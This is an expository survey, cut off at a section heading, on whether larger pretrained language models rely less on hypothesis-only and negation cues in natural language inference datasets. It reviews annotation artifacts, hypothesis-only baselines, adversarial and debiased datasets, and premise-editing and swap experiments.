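# Whether larger pretrained language models stop relying on hypothesis-only and negation cues

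## Natural language inference, its misleading cues and how reliance on them is measured

Natural language inference (NLI), also known as recognising textual entailment, is the task of labelling the relation between two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The label is entailment if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, contradiction if it cannot be true, and neutral if the premise does not determine whether it is true. For the premise "Two dogs are running through a field," the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment and "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral because the premise does not say whether the dogs are puppies or whether they are chasing a stick.

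Natural language inference is attractive as a benchmark because it requires little besides understanding. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) argue in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* that a system has to handle quantifiers, tense, coreference, belief and ambiguity, but hardly any other difficult machine learning problem. In 2018, however, several groups found that a system can often predict the label from the hypothesis alone in the two largest datasets. A word such as "never" appears with contradiction so regularly that a system can score well by reacting to the word. A cue is a surface feature like this, which predicts the label in a dataset without being a reason for it. Language models have since grown from millions of parameters to hundreds of billions, which raises the question of whether the larger ones rely on cues any less.

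### How crowd workers wrote the hypotheses

The sentences about the dogs come from the instructions given to the people who wrote the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), described in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015). Each worker saw a photograph's caption but not the photograph, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true, one that might be true, and one definitely false. About 2,500 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk produced 570,152 pairs. Four other annotators then labelled each of about 57,000 pairs. For 98% of these pairs, at least three of the five labels (including the writer's own) agreed, so wrong labels are not SNLI's main problem.

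Williams et al. built MultiNLI to cover a wider range of text than photo captions. Its 433,000 pairs draw their premises from ten genres, including telephone conversations, travel guides, fiction and the 9/11 Commission report. The method of collecting hypotheses hardly changed. The 387 annotators read one premise at a time and wrote one sentence that was definitely correct about it, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect.

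Every premise gets one hypothesis of each kind, so the three labels are almost equally common and a blind guess is right about a third of the time. The wording of the hypotheses is less balanced, because people who have to invent three sentences for each of many captions fall into routines that differ by label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) called the traces of these routines annotation artifacts. The hypotheses for one SNLI premise show three of them. From "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock", a worker made an entailment by dropping detail (there are "at least three people" on the dock), a neutral hypothesis by adding a motive (she sells the sticks "to help provide for her family") and a contradiction by adding "not" (she is not taking money for them).

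Workers showed the same habits throughout the corpus. For entailment, they replaced specific words with generic ones, such as "dog" with "animal", "guitar" with "instrument" and "beach" with "outdoors", and exact numbers with "some" or "at least". For neutral, they added details the premise could not confirm, such as an adjective like "tall" or "sad", a superlative, or a clause with "because". For contradiction, they used negation or described a state that rules out almost any activity, which is why "sleeping" is such a strong sign of contradiction in a corpus of action photographs. "Cat" is another, probably because many of the photographs show dogs.

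Gururangan and colleagues suspect that the instructions contributed to this. The example answers about the dogs contain "animals", "outdoors" and a purpose clause, and all three are associated with the same labels in the corpus as in the examples. This is plausible, but SNLI can't be used to check it because it has no second group of workers who were given different examples.

### How strongly single words go with a label

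To find the telling words, Gururangan and colleagues computed the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each word *w* and each label *c* in the training data:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w, c) = \log \frac{p(w, c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}$$

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the log of the ratio between how often a word and a label occur together and how often they would if they were independent. It is zero for a word spread evenly over the labels. With three equally common labels it cannot exceed log 3, the value for a word that occurs with only one label. Before the ratio was taken, 100 was added to every count. A word that occurs five times, always in contradictions, then has a count of 105 for contradiction and 100 for each of the other two labels, so its score is close to zero, whereas a word with a thousand such occurrences keeps most of its score. The highest-scoring words are therefore both unevenly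 distributed over the labels and reasonably common.

The top words for entailment include "outdoors", "instrument" and "animal" in SNLI, and "some", "something" and "various" in MultiNLI. "Because" and "popular" point to neutral in MultiNLI, and "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" are strong signs of contradiction. Yet none of the five top words for any label occurs in more than about 8% of the hypotheses with that label, so a model that exploits the wording has to pick up many weak signals. Together they are enough for a simple text classifier to label about two thirds of SNLI's test set correctly from the hypotheses alone.

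Hypothesis length is also a cue to the label. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has 9 tokens (words or punctuation marks), while 60% of entailed ones have 7 or fewer, which is consistent with workers writing entailments by removing information from the premise and neutral hypotheses by adding it. In 8.8% of entailed hypotheses, every word also appears in the premise, compared with 0.2% of other hypotheses. Detecting this overlap requires both sentences. The rule that a premise entails any hypothesis built from its words is known as the lexical overlap heuristic.

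Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, used a plainer measure, the share of a word's occurrences that carry a given label. These are some of the words on their list for SNLI:

| Word in the hypothesis | Label it goes with | Share with that label | Occurrences counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | contradiction | 100% | 52 |
| asleep | contradiction | 91% | 43 |
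| sleeping | contradiction | 88% | 108 |
| no | contradiction | 84% | 31 |
| tall | neutral | 93% | 44 |
| because | neutral | 83% | 23 |
| instrument | entailment | 90% | 20 |

The counts are small, so the exact shares are only rough. The contrast with the Multiple Premise Entailment dataset is more informative. Its annotators labelled hypotheses taken from existing photo captions instead of writing hypotheses to fit a label. Even for the words most associated with contradiction, only 50% to 67% of the hypotheses containing them have that label, and a classifier without the premises did no better than always giving the most common label.

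Crowd workers are not the only source of these cues. Poliak and colleagues examined ten datasets and found no general link between how a dataset was built and how strong its cues were. In one, which researchers had built largely by replacing words automatically, ungrammatical hypotheses tended not to follow from their premises. In another, which tests inferences about the properties of things in a sentence, a classifier could correctly label "Experts were sentient" true and "The campaign was sentient" false without the premise. That regularity is knowledge of the world, and whether it counts as a cue depends on what one thinks the task should test.

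Negation, which much later work examines, appears in 5% of examples in the development set of SNLI (the part used to check models while building them), compared with 31% in MultiNLI. Of the MultiNLI examples with a negation, 48% are contradictions, where chance would give about a third. Negation is therefore a useful but unreliable cue for contradiction, since just over half of them carry another label. Williams and colleagues trained neural network models that were two or three percentage points more accurate on examples with negation than on the whole set. They took this as a possible sign that the models were tracking negation, and a difference that small hardly supports a stronger conclusion.

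These cues do not make individual examples wrong. "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks" does contradict its premise. The problem is how often each cue appears with each label, which is hard to correct afterwards. Gururangan and colleagues point out that deleting every contradiction containing "no" would leave the word mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, where it would become a cue for those labels.

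### The models and their sizes

The systems of 2018 learned the task almost from scratch, from the NLI pairs and a ready-made table of word meanings. A pretrained language model starts with much more, because developers have already set its parameters, or weights (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), by training it on a large quantity of ordinary, unlabeled text. Two kinds of model matter here. An encoder, such as Google's BERT of 2018, takes in the whole input at once, so its representation of each word can draw on the words on both sides. It learns in pretraining by filling in hidden words. A decoder, such as the GPT models, works from left to right and learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one.

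Researchers can get an NLI label from a pretrained language model by fine-tuning or by prompting. In fine-tuning, they attach a small classifier with three outputs and continue training on labelled pairs, usually the 393,000 training pairs of MultiNLI. The model also learns any cues in those pairs. Each run depends on a seed, the random number that sets the classifier's starting weights and the order of the examples. In prompting, the weights stay fixed. The researcher writes the premise, hypothesis and question as text, sometimes after a few solved examples, and takes the model's continuation as its answer. A prompted model has not been fine-tuned on MultiNLI, so it can't have learned there that "never" goes with contradiction, but it may have picked up such patterns from its pretraining text or the solved examples.

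The parameter counts for the encoders below come from *Generalization in NLI* (Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers, 2021). RoBERTa is Facebook's retrained version of BERT. Microsoft and NVIDIA built the decoder in the last row.

| Model | Kind | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | encoder | 4.4 million |
| BERT-small | encoder | 29.1 million |
| BERT-medium | encoder | 41.7 million |
| BERT-base | encoder | 110 million |
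| RoBERTa-base | encoder | 125 million |
| BERT-large | encoder | 340 million |
| RoBERTa-large | encoder | 355 million |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | decoder | 530 billion |

RoBERTa-large has about 80 times as many parameters as BERT-tiny, and the model in the last row has about 1,500 times as many as RoBERTa-large. That last model is also of a different kind, and researchers usually prompt it rather than fine-tune it.

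### Presence, use and size

Claims about models and cues tend to run together three questions that need different evidence:

1. Is the cue present in the data?
2. Does a model that receives both premise and hypothesis use it?
3. Does that use decline as models get larger?

Word counts can show whether a cue is present, and so can a hypothesis-only classifier, a model that learns to predict the label without the premise. If the classifier beats guessing, the hypotheses contain something that gives the labels away. If it doesn't, there may still be misleading cues, because some patterns appear only when the premise and hypothesis are compared. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) gives SNLI pairs in which the premise mentions a camera and a hypothesis about a crying child is a contradiction, presumably because children smile for photographs. The word "camera" is not evidence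 about whether a child is crying, but a hypothesis-only classifier can't detect this cue because it never sees the premise.

A classifier's success without the premise also does not show that models given the premise rely on the same cues. The classifier has only the cues to learn from, whereas a model with premises has an alternative. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of ways to expose weaknesses in NLI data and models, takes an above-chance score on partial input as a hint of spurious correlations and as a suggestion that models learn to exploit them, but the second does not follow from the first. Srikanth and Rudinger made this argument in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022), and tested it. They took examples that a partial-input classifier labels correctly and edited the context (in ordinary NLI, the premise) so that the correct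 label changed. RoBERTa-base, fine-tuned on the full pairs, could still follow the premise against a strong signal in the hypothesis. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended the method to more tasks and datasets and to prompting with solved examples, and found that some models trained on full inputs do rely on the partial input, depending on the task and the data. The general "they don't" in the 2022 title therefore seems too broad a conclusion from tests of one encoder on two datasets.

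Researchers have several other tests of use:

- A hard subset keeps only the test examples that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, so that a model which leans on the same cues should do worse there.
- A stress test is a set of examples built or altered to isolate one weakness, such as the lexical overlap heuristic.
- A contrast set contains test examples with a minimal edit that changes the correct label, and a model that goes by an unedited cue will miss the change.
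- Worst-group accuracy sorts examples by label and by whether a cue is present, and reports the score of the group that fares worst (entailments with a negation, say).
- The heuristic gap is the accuracy on examples that fit a heuristic minus the accuracy on those that break it.

Another way to measure reliance on a cue is to change the cue while keeping the correct answer the same. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) does this with models that judge where an AI agent's run went wrong, reasoning that any change in a model's answer must then come from the cue.

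To find out whether larger models rely less on these cues, researchers have to repeat the same test of whether a model uses them on models of several sizes. Surveys do not always draw on such comparisons. *Learning Shortcuts* (Bihani and Rayz, 2024) concludes that large language models depend heavily on superficial information, but most of the performance drops it cites come from BERT and similar models. Those results establish the problem at around a hundred million parameters, but do not show whether it persists in models a thousand times larger.

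Even comparing models within a proper series of sizes rarely isolates the effect of size, because developers usually also give the larger model more text, train it for longer and change the recipe. RoBERTa-base has 15 million more parameters than BERT-base, but it was also pretrained on roughly ten times as much text. On HANS, a stress test for the lexical overlap heuristic, Bhargava and colleagues found that RoBERTa-base scored about the same as BERT-large, which has nearly three times as many parameters. The fine-tuning software also affected scores. BERT-base averaged 54% on HANS, where guessing gives 50%, with a widely used training program, and 69% with the researchers' own.

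## Hypothesis-only classifiers of growing size, and what their accuracy shows

Researchers build a hypothesis-only classifier by removing the premise from every training and test pair, keeping the labels, and training a new model on the hypotheses alone. They then compare its test accuracy with the majority baseline, the accuracy of always giving the most common label, which is about 34% on SNLI and 35% on MultiNLI.

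A hypothesis-only classifier has to be a newly trained model. Hiding the premise at test time from a model trained on full pairs would take less effort, but Elazar and colleagues point out in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* that the result would be hard to interpret. If the model kept its answer, it might have been ignoring the premise all along, or it might just be behaving oddly on an input unlike any in its training data.

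Poliak and colleagues adapted InferSent, a competitive NLI system of the time, to use only the hypothesis. The model reads the sentence in both directions, encodes it as a vector and passes that vector to a small classifier. Its word vectors were trained on 840 billion tokens of web text. The model scored 69.0% on SNLI's test set, double the baseline. On MultiNLI, it scored 55.5% on a development set from the same genres as the training data and 55.2% on one from other genres.

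### Accuracy by model size

Simpler classifiers did nearly as well. In *HypoNLI* (2020), a small network given only which words occurred reached 60.2% accuracy on SNLI and 49.8% on MultiNLI. With multi-word patterns as input, it reached 64.4% and 52.9%. fastText, which classifies the average of a text's word vectors, reached 67.2% and 53.7%.

Most scores for pretrained models come from papers with some other purpose. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, trained a hypothesis-only RoBERTa to check their new dataset. Saxon, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *PECO*, used RoBERTa-large to look for cues in ten datasets. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, needed an SNLI score to compare with scores on hypotheses that language models had written. The table adds results from three papers on what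 such scores mean, by Elazar and colleagues; Srikanth and Rudinger; and Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber. Where a paper's model could be either the base or the large version, the table lists both. T5 is Google's encoder-decoder, which reads the whole input as BERT does and then generates its answer token by token.

| Classifier, given the hypothesis only | Parameters | SNLI (%) | MultiNLI (%) | Source |
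|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common label | none | 34.3 | 35.4 | *HypoNLI* |
| Naive Bayes on single words | not pretrained | 64 | – | Proebsting and Poliak |
| fastText | not pretrained | 67.2 | 53.7 | *HypoNLI* |
| InferSent | pretrained word vectors only | 69.0 | 55.5 | Poliak and colleagues |
| BERT | 110 or 340 million | 70.1 | – | Feng and colleagues |
| BERT-base | 110 million | 72 | – | Proebsting and Poliak |
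| RoBERTa-base | 125 million | 70 | – | Srikanth and Rudinger |
| RoBERTa | 125 or 355 million | 71.8 | 62.0 | Nie and colleagues |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 71.6 | about 60 | Saxon and colleagues |
| T5-1.1-large | about 780 million | – | 61.7 | Elazar and colleagues |

The rows differ in more than model size, so gaps of a point or two mean little. Nie and colleagues trained on all 943,000 pairs in SNLI and MultiNLI, whereas Proebsting and Poliak used a third of SNLI's training premises and tested on 6,525 pairs.

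On SNLI, hypothesis-only classifiers reach most of their final accuracy without pretraining. Naive Bayes, which adds up each word's separate evidence for each label, gets 64%. Every pretrained encoder gets between 70% and 72%, and RoBERTa-large does no better than a BERT-base with a third of its parameters and a quarter of the training data. Accuracy is flat from about 110 million parameters upwards.

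Pretraining helped more on MultiNLI, where it added five or six points to InferSent's score. Beyond that gain, accuracy seems to level off there too. Elazar and colleagues trained models from six families, each at its base and its large size, and the best of the twelve reached 61.7%, about the same as Nie and colleagues' RoBERTa. The hypotheses may contain no more information about the labels than these models already find. Workers can write the same sentence as an entailment of one premise and a contradiction of another, and a classifier that sees only the hypothesis must get at least one of them wrong.

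The measurements stop at T5-1.1-large. None of these groups trained a hypothesis-only classifier on an encoder with billions of parameters or on a fine-tuned decoder, and Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, still used BERT-base. There are also no scores for BERT-tiny, BERT-small or BERT-medium. Within the measured range, larger pretrained models don't lose the ability to exploit cues in the hypotheses, so if they rely on those cues less when they can see the premise, it is not because they have trouble finding them.

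### What a higher score can mean

The accuracy of a hypothesis-only classifier depends on the learner as well as the data, because it measures how much information about the label that particular learner can extract from the hypotheses. For example, in 2018 InferSent did no better on the hypotheses of SICK, a dataset built by applying rules to existing sentences, than always giving the most common label. Saxon and colleagues' RoBERTa-large got 60.0% on them, against a baseline of 56.0%. A dataset that seemed free of hypothesis-only cues when tested with InferSent therefore showed slight signs of them with a larger classifier.

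A classifier can also use information in the hypothesis that isn't an artifact. One hypothesis in the SciTail dataset, which comes from school science questions, is "Humans typically have 23 pairs of chromosomes". A classifier that has picked up some biology can tell that this is true, and a true statement is more likely than a false one to follow from a science text. Poliak and colleagues accepted that such background knowledge might count as language understanding, although the task is meant to be about two sentences. On the dataset that asks about the properties of things in a sentence (whether experts are sentient, for instance), their classifier scored 86.6%, above the best published result of 80.6% for a system with both sentences. It's hard to say how much of that accuracy comes from knowledge about the things described and how much from peculiarities of the data.

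This matters for size because larger pretrained models encode more facts. A larger hypothesis-only classifier could therefore overtake a smaller one without being any better at detecting crowd workers' habits. The pattern in the table is compatible with this. MultiNLI's premises include travel guides and a government report, and its hypotheses include checkable claims such as "Kyoto has a kabuki troupe and so does Osaka". SNLI's hypotheses are mostly about unnamed people in photographs, so there are no facts about them to learn in pretraining, which added only two or three points on that dataset. But the cues in MultiNLI's ten genres may also be subtler than those in photo captions and require a stronger model to detect. None of these papers sorted MultiNLI's hypotheses into checkable facts and everything else to see where the pretrained models gain, which would help to separate the two explanations.

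Elazar and colleagues found a similar result in reading comprehension, where a model must find the answer to a question in a passage. The encoder DeBERTa-large scored 98.5% on one dataset after training on partial inputs. Elazar and colleagues attribute such results to knowledge from pretraining on similar text and to rules of thumb about grammar. Prompted decoders can also judge a hypothesis using memorized knowledge, without training on NLI labels.

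### Datasets designed to avoid the cues

Dataset builders responded to the findings of 2018 by changing how people write hypotheses. In Adversarial NLI, a worker saw a passage and a target label and had to write a hypothesis that a model would label wrongly. Other people then checked that the intended label was right. Nie and colleagues ran three rounds, using BERT-large as the model in the first and stronger RoBERTa models in the next two. They filled the test sets only with examples that the model had labeled wrongly.

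The cues that a hypothesis-only RoBERTa learned from SNLI and MultiNLI did not help it on Adversarial NLI, where it scored 33.1%, 29.4% and 32.2% on the three rounds and guessing gives 33%. This is partly because an example enters the test set only if a model trained on those same datasets fails on it. The new hypotheses also contain cues of their own, since a hypothesis-only RoBERTa trained on the new data alone scored 51.0%, 42.6% and 41.5%. Nie and colleagues describe this as slightly above chance and suggest that contradictions may still contain more negation. "Slightly" fits the later two rounds better than the first. In those two rounds, seeing the passage gave little advantage. RoBERTa trained on all the data scored 48.9% and 44.4% with the passage, and 46.3% and 42.8% with only the hypothesis.

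Saxon and colleagues tested whether such efforts had worked more generally. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on each English dataset twice, once on full pairs and once on the single sentence that annotators or a program had written, and used a multilingual and a Chinese encoder for the two datasets that needed one. These are the hypothesis-only results for SNLI and four datasets whose makers had tried to remove cues:

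| Dataset | How its hypotheses came about | Hypothesis only (%) | Majority baseline (%) | Full input (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | workers wrote to fit a label | 71.6 | 33.8 | 90.6 |
| Adversarial NLI | workers wrote to fool a model | 48.2 | 33.5 | 54.0 |
| Counterfactually augmented NLI | people edited SNLI examples to change the label | 39.0 | 33.9 | 84.7 |
| "Debiased" SNLI | a program generated pairs meant to lack SNLI's cues | 65.3 | 35.5 | 95.6 |
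| "Debiased" MultiNLI | a program did the same for MultiNLI | 57.1 | 36.2 | 96.9 |

The paper's text and baselines imply accuracies of 51.0%, 48.1% and 48.1% on the three rounds of Adversarial NLI. Its results table lists 67.5, 82.1 and 90.1 in the accuracy column, but those are percentages of the best published model's accuracy.

The edited dataset shows the least single-sentence bias by a wide margin. A classifier scores five points above the baseline from its hypotheses alone and eight from its premises alone, while a model given both sentences reaches 84.7%. But the dataset has only 8,300 training pairs, against 550,000 for SNLI, so a classifier trained on more examples might find more cues. The machine-generated datasets are disappointing. Classifier accuracy on the "debiased" SNLI is only six points below that on the original, and Saxon and colleagues suspect that the generation process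 removed old cues and introduced new ones. These two datasets had no test sets, so the researchers split off their own, and they concede that luck in the split may have affected the scores.

XNLI, one of the ten datasets, consists of MultiNLI-style examples that people translated into 14 other languages, so it can test whether the cues depend on English wording. Saxon and colleagues trained a multilingual encoder on the English hypotheses of MultiNLI and tested it on the translations. It scored 55.0%, nearly 22 points above the baseline, and they conclude that the cues lie largely in meaning. That seems right as far as it goes, but the experiment rules out only cues tied to English spelling. Single words could still be cues, because a multilingual model represents "never" and its translations in similar ways.

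Their paper is named after PECO (progressive evaluation of cluster outliers), a score for locating cues inside a dataset. A model fine-tuned on full pairs turns each annotator-written sentence into a vector, and an algorithm sorts the vectors into 50 clusters. If the sentences contained no cues to the label, every cluster would have the three labels in roughly the same proportions as the whole dataset. PECO measures how many clusters depart from those proportions, and by how much. SNLI scores 14 and the edited dataset about 5.5. How strongly the score correlates with hypothesis-only accuracy is uncertain, because the paper reports a correlation of 0.64 in one passage and 0.36 in another for what looks like the same comparison.

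### Hypotheses written by language models

Researchers increasingly generate datasets with language models, which may leave the same cues to the label in their hypotheses as crowd workers do. Proebsting and Poliak gave SNLI's original instructions to GPT-4, the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and PaLM 2. Each model wrote one entailed, one neutral and one contradictory hypothesis for each premise in SNLI's development set and for each of a third of its training premises. Proebsting and Poliak then checked 300 pairs per model by hand. They agreed with the intended label on 94.3% of GPT-4's pairs, 89.7% of Llama's and 83.7% of Mistral's, compared with 92.7% for SNLI itself. They dropped PaLM 2, for which agreement was 77.0%.

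They trained a hypothesis-only BERT on each set and tested it on all of them. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Trained on hypotheses by | Tested on SNLI | Tested on Llama 2 | Tested on Mistral | Tested on GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI's crowd workers | 72 | 70 | 65 | 88 |
| Llama 2 | 58 | 91 | 70 | 81 |
| Mistral | 51 | 77 | 86 | 72 |
| GPT-4 | 65 | 73 | 68 | 96 |

Hypotheses written by each language model reveal the label far more often than those written by crowd workers. More surprisingly, a classifier trained on human-written hypotheses scores 88% on GPT-4's, 16 points higher than on other human-written hypotheses. Naive Bayes shows the same pattern, scoring 82% on GPT-4's hypotheses and 64% on SNLI's.

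The word lists suggest that this is because GPT-4 follows the crowd workers' routines more strictly than they do. It writes entailments with generic words (97% of the hypotheses containing "outdoors" in its data are entailments), neutral hypotheses with purposes and relationships ("friends", "enjoying"), and contradictions with an activity that excludes the one in the premise. The phrase "swimming in a pool" occurs in more than 10,000 of the roughly 45,000 contradictions in its training set. With only ten well-chosen words, Naive Bayes exceeds 60% accuracy on each of the three machine-written sets but barely beats the baseline on SNLI.

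GPT-4 might also have seen SNLI during training. Proebsting and Poliak found that GPT-4's hypotheses and the originals shared about a fifth of the words in each pair, and their 2025 manual review of thousands of examples found no general paraphrasing. Copying is therefore unlikely, but GPT-4 could still have learned SNLI's style without reproducing its sentences.

The language models' hypotheses also give some evidence on whether the example answers in the instructions shaped the cues, a question SNLI can't settle. Several of the telltale words occur in the prompt: "There" for entailment, "Someone" and "catch" for Llama's neutral hypotheses, and "couch" for Mistral's contradictions. But language models are known to repeat material from their prompts, so example answers may not influence people in the same way.

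Hypothesis-only accuracy is 86% on hypotheses written by Mistral (7 billion parameters), 91% on those by Llama (70 billion), and 96% on those by GPT-4, whose size OpenAI has not published. Three models from three companies are too few to show that larger models leave stronger cues in what they write, but the results do not suggest that they leave weaker ones. The results apply only to unfiltered output from a single prompt, by models from 2023.

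### What a classifier at chance can miss

A dataset can be flawed even if a hypothesis-only classifier does no better than chance on it. Feng and colleagues showed this with two modified versions of SNLI. In the first, they copied each example three times, gave each copy a different label, and replaced the premise with the name of that label. The hypothesis "Animals are outdoors" now occurs once with each label, so no hypothesis-only classifier can beat chance, but a model given both sentences only has to read the label in the premise.

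A premise-only classifier would detect this trick, so in the second version Feng and colleagues split the label across both sentences by starting each with a code word. If the premise has A, then B in the hypothesis means entailment, F means contradiction and D means neutral. If the premise has C, then B means contradiction, F means neutral and D means entailment. A third set of pairings completes the scheme. Each code word appears equally often with all three labels, so it doesn't help predict the label by itself, but the pair always determines it. A full-input model can therefore label every example correctly without understanding English.

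These are extreme cases by design, so Feng and colleagues also looked for similar patterns in the real SNLI. They gave a hypothesis-only BERT one extra word, the last noun of the premise. Its accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the examples it had previously got wrong. The pairs about cameras and crying children come from this experiment. Feng and colleagues consider the extra word useless to a human reader, which is true of those pairs but not of all pairs. For example, a premise that ends in "beach" is fair evidence for a hypothesis that says "outdoors". The 15% is therefore better read as an upper limit on what this pattern contributes.

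Their warning also applies to datasets filtered with such classifiers. SWAG, a multiple-choice test of what happens next in a situation, excludes answers that a group of simple classifiers could pick out. BERT, given the full input, later solved it easily. Such a filter removes only the cues that its own classifiers can find, and a larger model may find others.

### What the score leaves open about models that see the premise

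Suppose a model with both sentences gets 90% of a test set right and a hypothesis-only classifier gets 70%. The full-input model makes 10 mistakes in every 100 examples. Even if all ten fall among the classifier's 70 correct answers, the two models are right together on 60 examples, and they obviously can't be right together on more than 70. In general, if *f* and *h* are the two accuracies,

$$f + h - 1 \;\le\; P(\text{both right}) \;\le\; \min(f, h)$$

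The 60 to 70 shared correct answers do not show how the model reached them. At the lower end, it gets 60 of the 70 examples that the classifier gets right and all 30 of the rest, which would be strange for a model that relies heavily on cues. At the upper end, it gets all 70 but only 20 of the other 30. That could mean the model relies on cues and struggles without them, or that it reads carefully and the other 30 examples are harder. A perfect reader would also share exactly 70 correct answers with the classifier. So even the exact overlap would not show whether a model relies on cues, and accuracy on hard subsets, which comes from the same counts, has part of the same problem. For Nie and colleagues' RoBERTa, the overlap is between 64.4% and 71.8% on SNLI and between 52.8% and 62.0% on MultiNLI.

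Saxon and colleagues nonetheless conclude that full-input models do rely on the cues. Across their datasets, where the hypothesis-only version of a model recovered more of the full version's accuracy, the two versions also gave the same answer more often (a correlation of 0.69). Where the hypothesis-only version scored higher, the two tended to be sensitive to the same words (0.57). These correlations are weak support for the conclusion, because two models that are both right more often will agree more often, whatever their methods. Some of the figures are also inconsistent. On SNLI, accuracies of 90.6% and 71.6% mean that both versions must be right, and so agree, on at least 62.2% of examples, but the agreement rates in the paper work out at about 50%.

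To learn what a full-input model does, researchers have to change its input or its examples. One common check, according to *Auditing Failure Attribution*, is to test on examples by writers whose work was not in the training data. Nie and colleagues included a set of such examples in the Adversarial NLI test. After training on all the data, RoBERTa scored 53.7% on the whole test and 49.7% on the unfamiliar writers' examples, and BERT fell from 49.3% to 44.2%. A RoBERTa trained only on SNLI and MultiNLI scored 31% on both, so the unfamiliar writers' examples don't seem to be harder. Nie and colleagues call the differences negligible, but a drop of four or five points from about fifty suggests that the models rely somewhat on the habits of particular writers.

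Srikanth and Rudinger, who edited premises to change the correct label, started from a RoBERTa-base that scored 91% on SNLI's full pairs, against the 70% in the table without premises. They edited only test examples on which either the hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had been right. One hypothesis states that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original premise had her walking the ox in a green field, a contradiction, and the new one has the ox carrying her through the Sahara. They made 50 examples for each of the six possible changes of label, and a second researcher checked the labels without seeing the intended ones. The full-input model, with no further training, gave the right new label this often:

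| Original label | New label: entailment | New label: neutral | New label: contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

RoBERTa-base averages 73%, whereas a model that used only the hypothesis and had been right before the edit would score zero. A word-counting model given the full pairs scored 16%, so the edits had not introduced obvious new cues. RoBERTa-base therefore clearly uses the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger found much the same on 300 examples of a related task, judging whether a further sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely. The model was right on about three quarters of them.

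They report accuracy consistently above 70%, but it was only 42% for neutral examples turned into entailments. The model may have kept its old answer because of neutral cues, such as an added purpose or adjective. The low figure may also only reflect that entailment is the most demanding label, since the premise has to confirm every detail. With 50 examples per cell, the figure could easily be ten points off in either direction. The 73% accuracy on edited examples is also well below the 91% on ordinary test examples. One of the researchers wrote all the edits by hand, so we can't tell how much of this gap comes from reliance on cues and how much from unusual writing.

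Elazar and colleagues replaced hand-editing with a random swap, which let them test many models at two sizes. They took the examples that a model labels entailment or contradiction, exchanged the premise for one from a random other example, and counted how often the model changed its answer. Two unrelated sentences should be neutral, and in MultiNLI this held for all 50 swapped pairs they checked by hand. A model that still answers "contradiction" has probably been going by the hypothesis. (They left out SNLI, where only 70% of swapped pairs were neutral because so many captions are about "a man" or "a woman" who could be the same person.) These are the shares of changed answers for models fine-tuned on MultiNLI:

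| Model family | Base size | Large size |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 74.6% | 64.3% |
| RoBERTa | 73.4% | 69.8% |
| DeBERTa | 78.8% | 68.6% |
| T5 | 81.3% | 71.5% |
| T5-1.1 | 46.9% | 79.4% |
| Flan-T5 | 81.8% | 77.1% |

In five of six families, the larger model was less responsive to the premise, by between four and ten points. This is the closest these experiments come to a direct test of size, and it is evidence against the idea that larger models rely less on the hypothesis. The exception, T5-1.1, is hard to interpret because neither size beat guessing on two of the other datasets. Elazar and colleagues repeated the random swaps but do not report several training runs per model, so some of the gaps could be due to the random seed. The test also excludes examples that a model labels neutral, and a model that relied on lexical overlap would pass it easily, since random sentences share few words.

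The swap test also confirms that hypothesis-only accuracy is a poor guide to how much a model relies on the hypothesis alone when it is given the premise too. T5-1.1-large had the highest hypothesis-only accuracy on MultiNLI of the twelve models, yet with both sentences it was the most responsive of the large models to the swap. In reading comprehension, models did extremely well with half the input, but those given all of it still changed their answers more than 95% of the time in the swap test.

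Size had a different effect when the researchers prompted models without solved examples. The share of changed answers on MultiNLI fell from 76.6% for T5-base to 70.5% for the 3-billion-parameter T5. For Flan-T5, which has the same architecture but was also trained on instructions for 1,836 tasks, the share rose from 66.5% at the base size to 94.8% at the large size and 98.9% at 3 billion parameters. The effect of size seems to depend on what a model learned after pretraining.

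Changing the training data had an even stronger effect. Elazar and colleagues fine-tuned T5-large on MultiNLI again, but added examples that had a random premise in place of the real one and were labeled neutral. Accuracy on ordinary examples stayed at 89.3%, and the share of changed answers rose from 71.5% to 99.7%.

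## Negation words and the worst-served examples in MultiNLI

A model can rely heavily on the word "never" and still score well, because the word usually indicates the right label. This reliance lowers its score only on the few examples where the word is misleading. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) turned MultiNLI into a benchmark that scores those examples separately.

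### Six groups of examples

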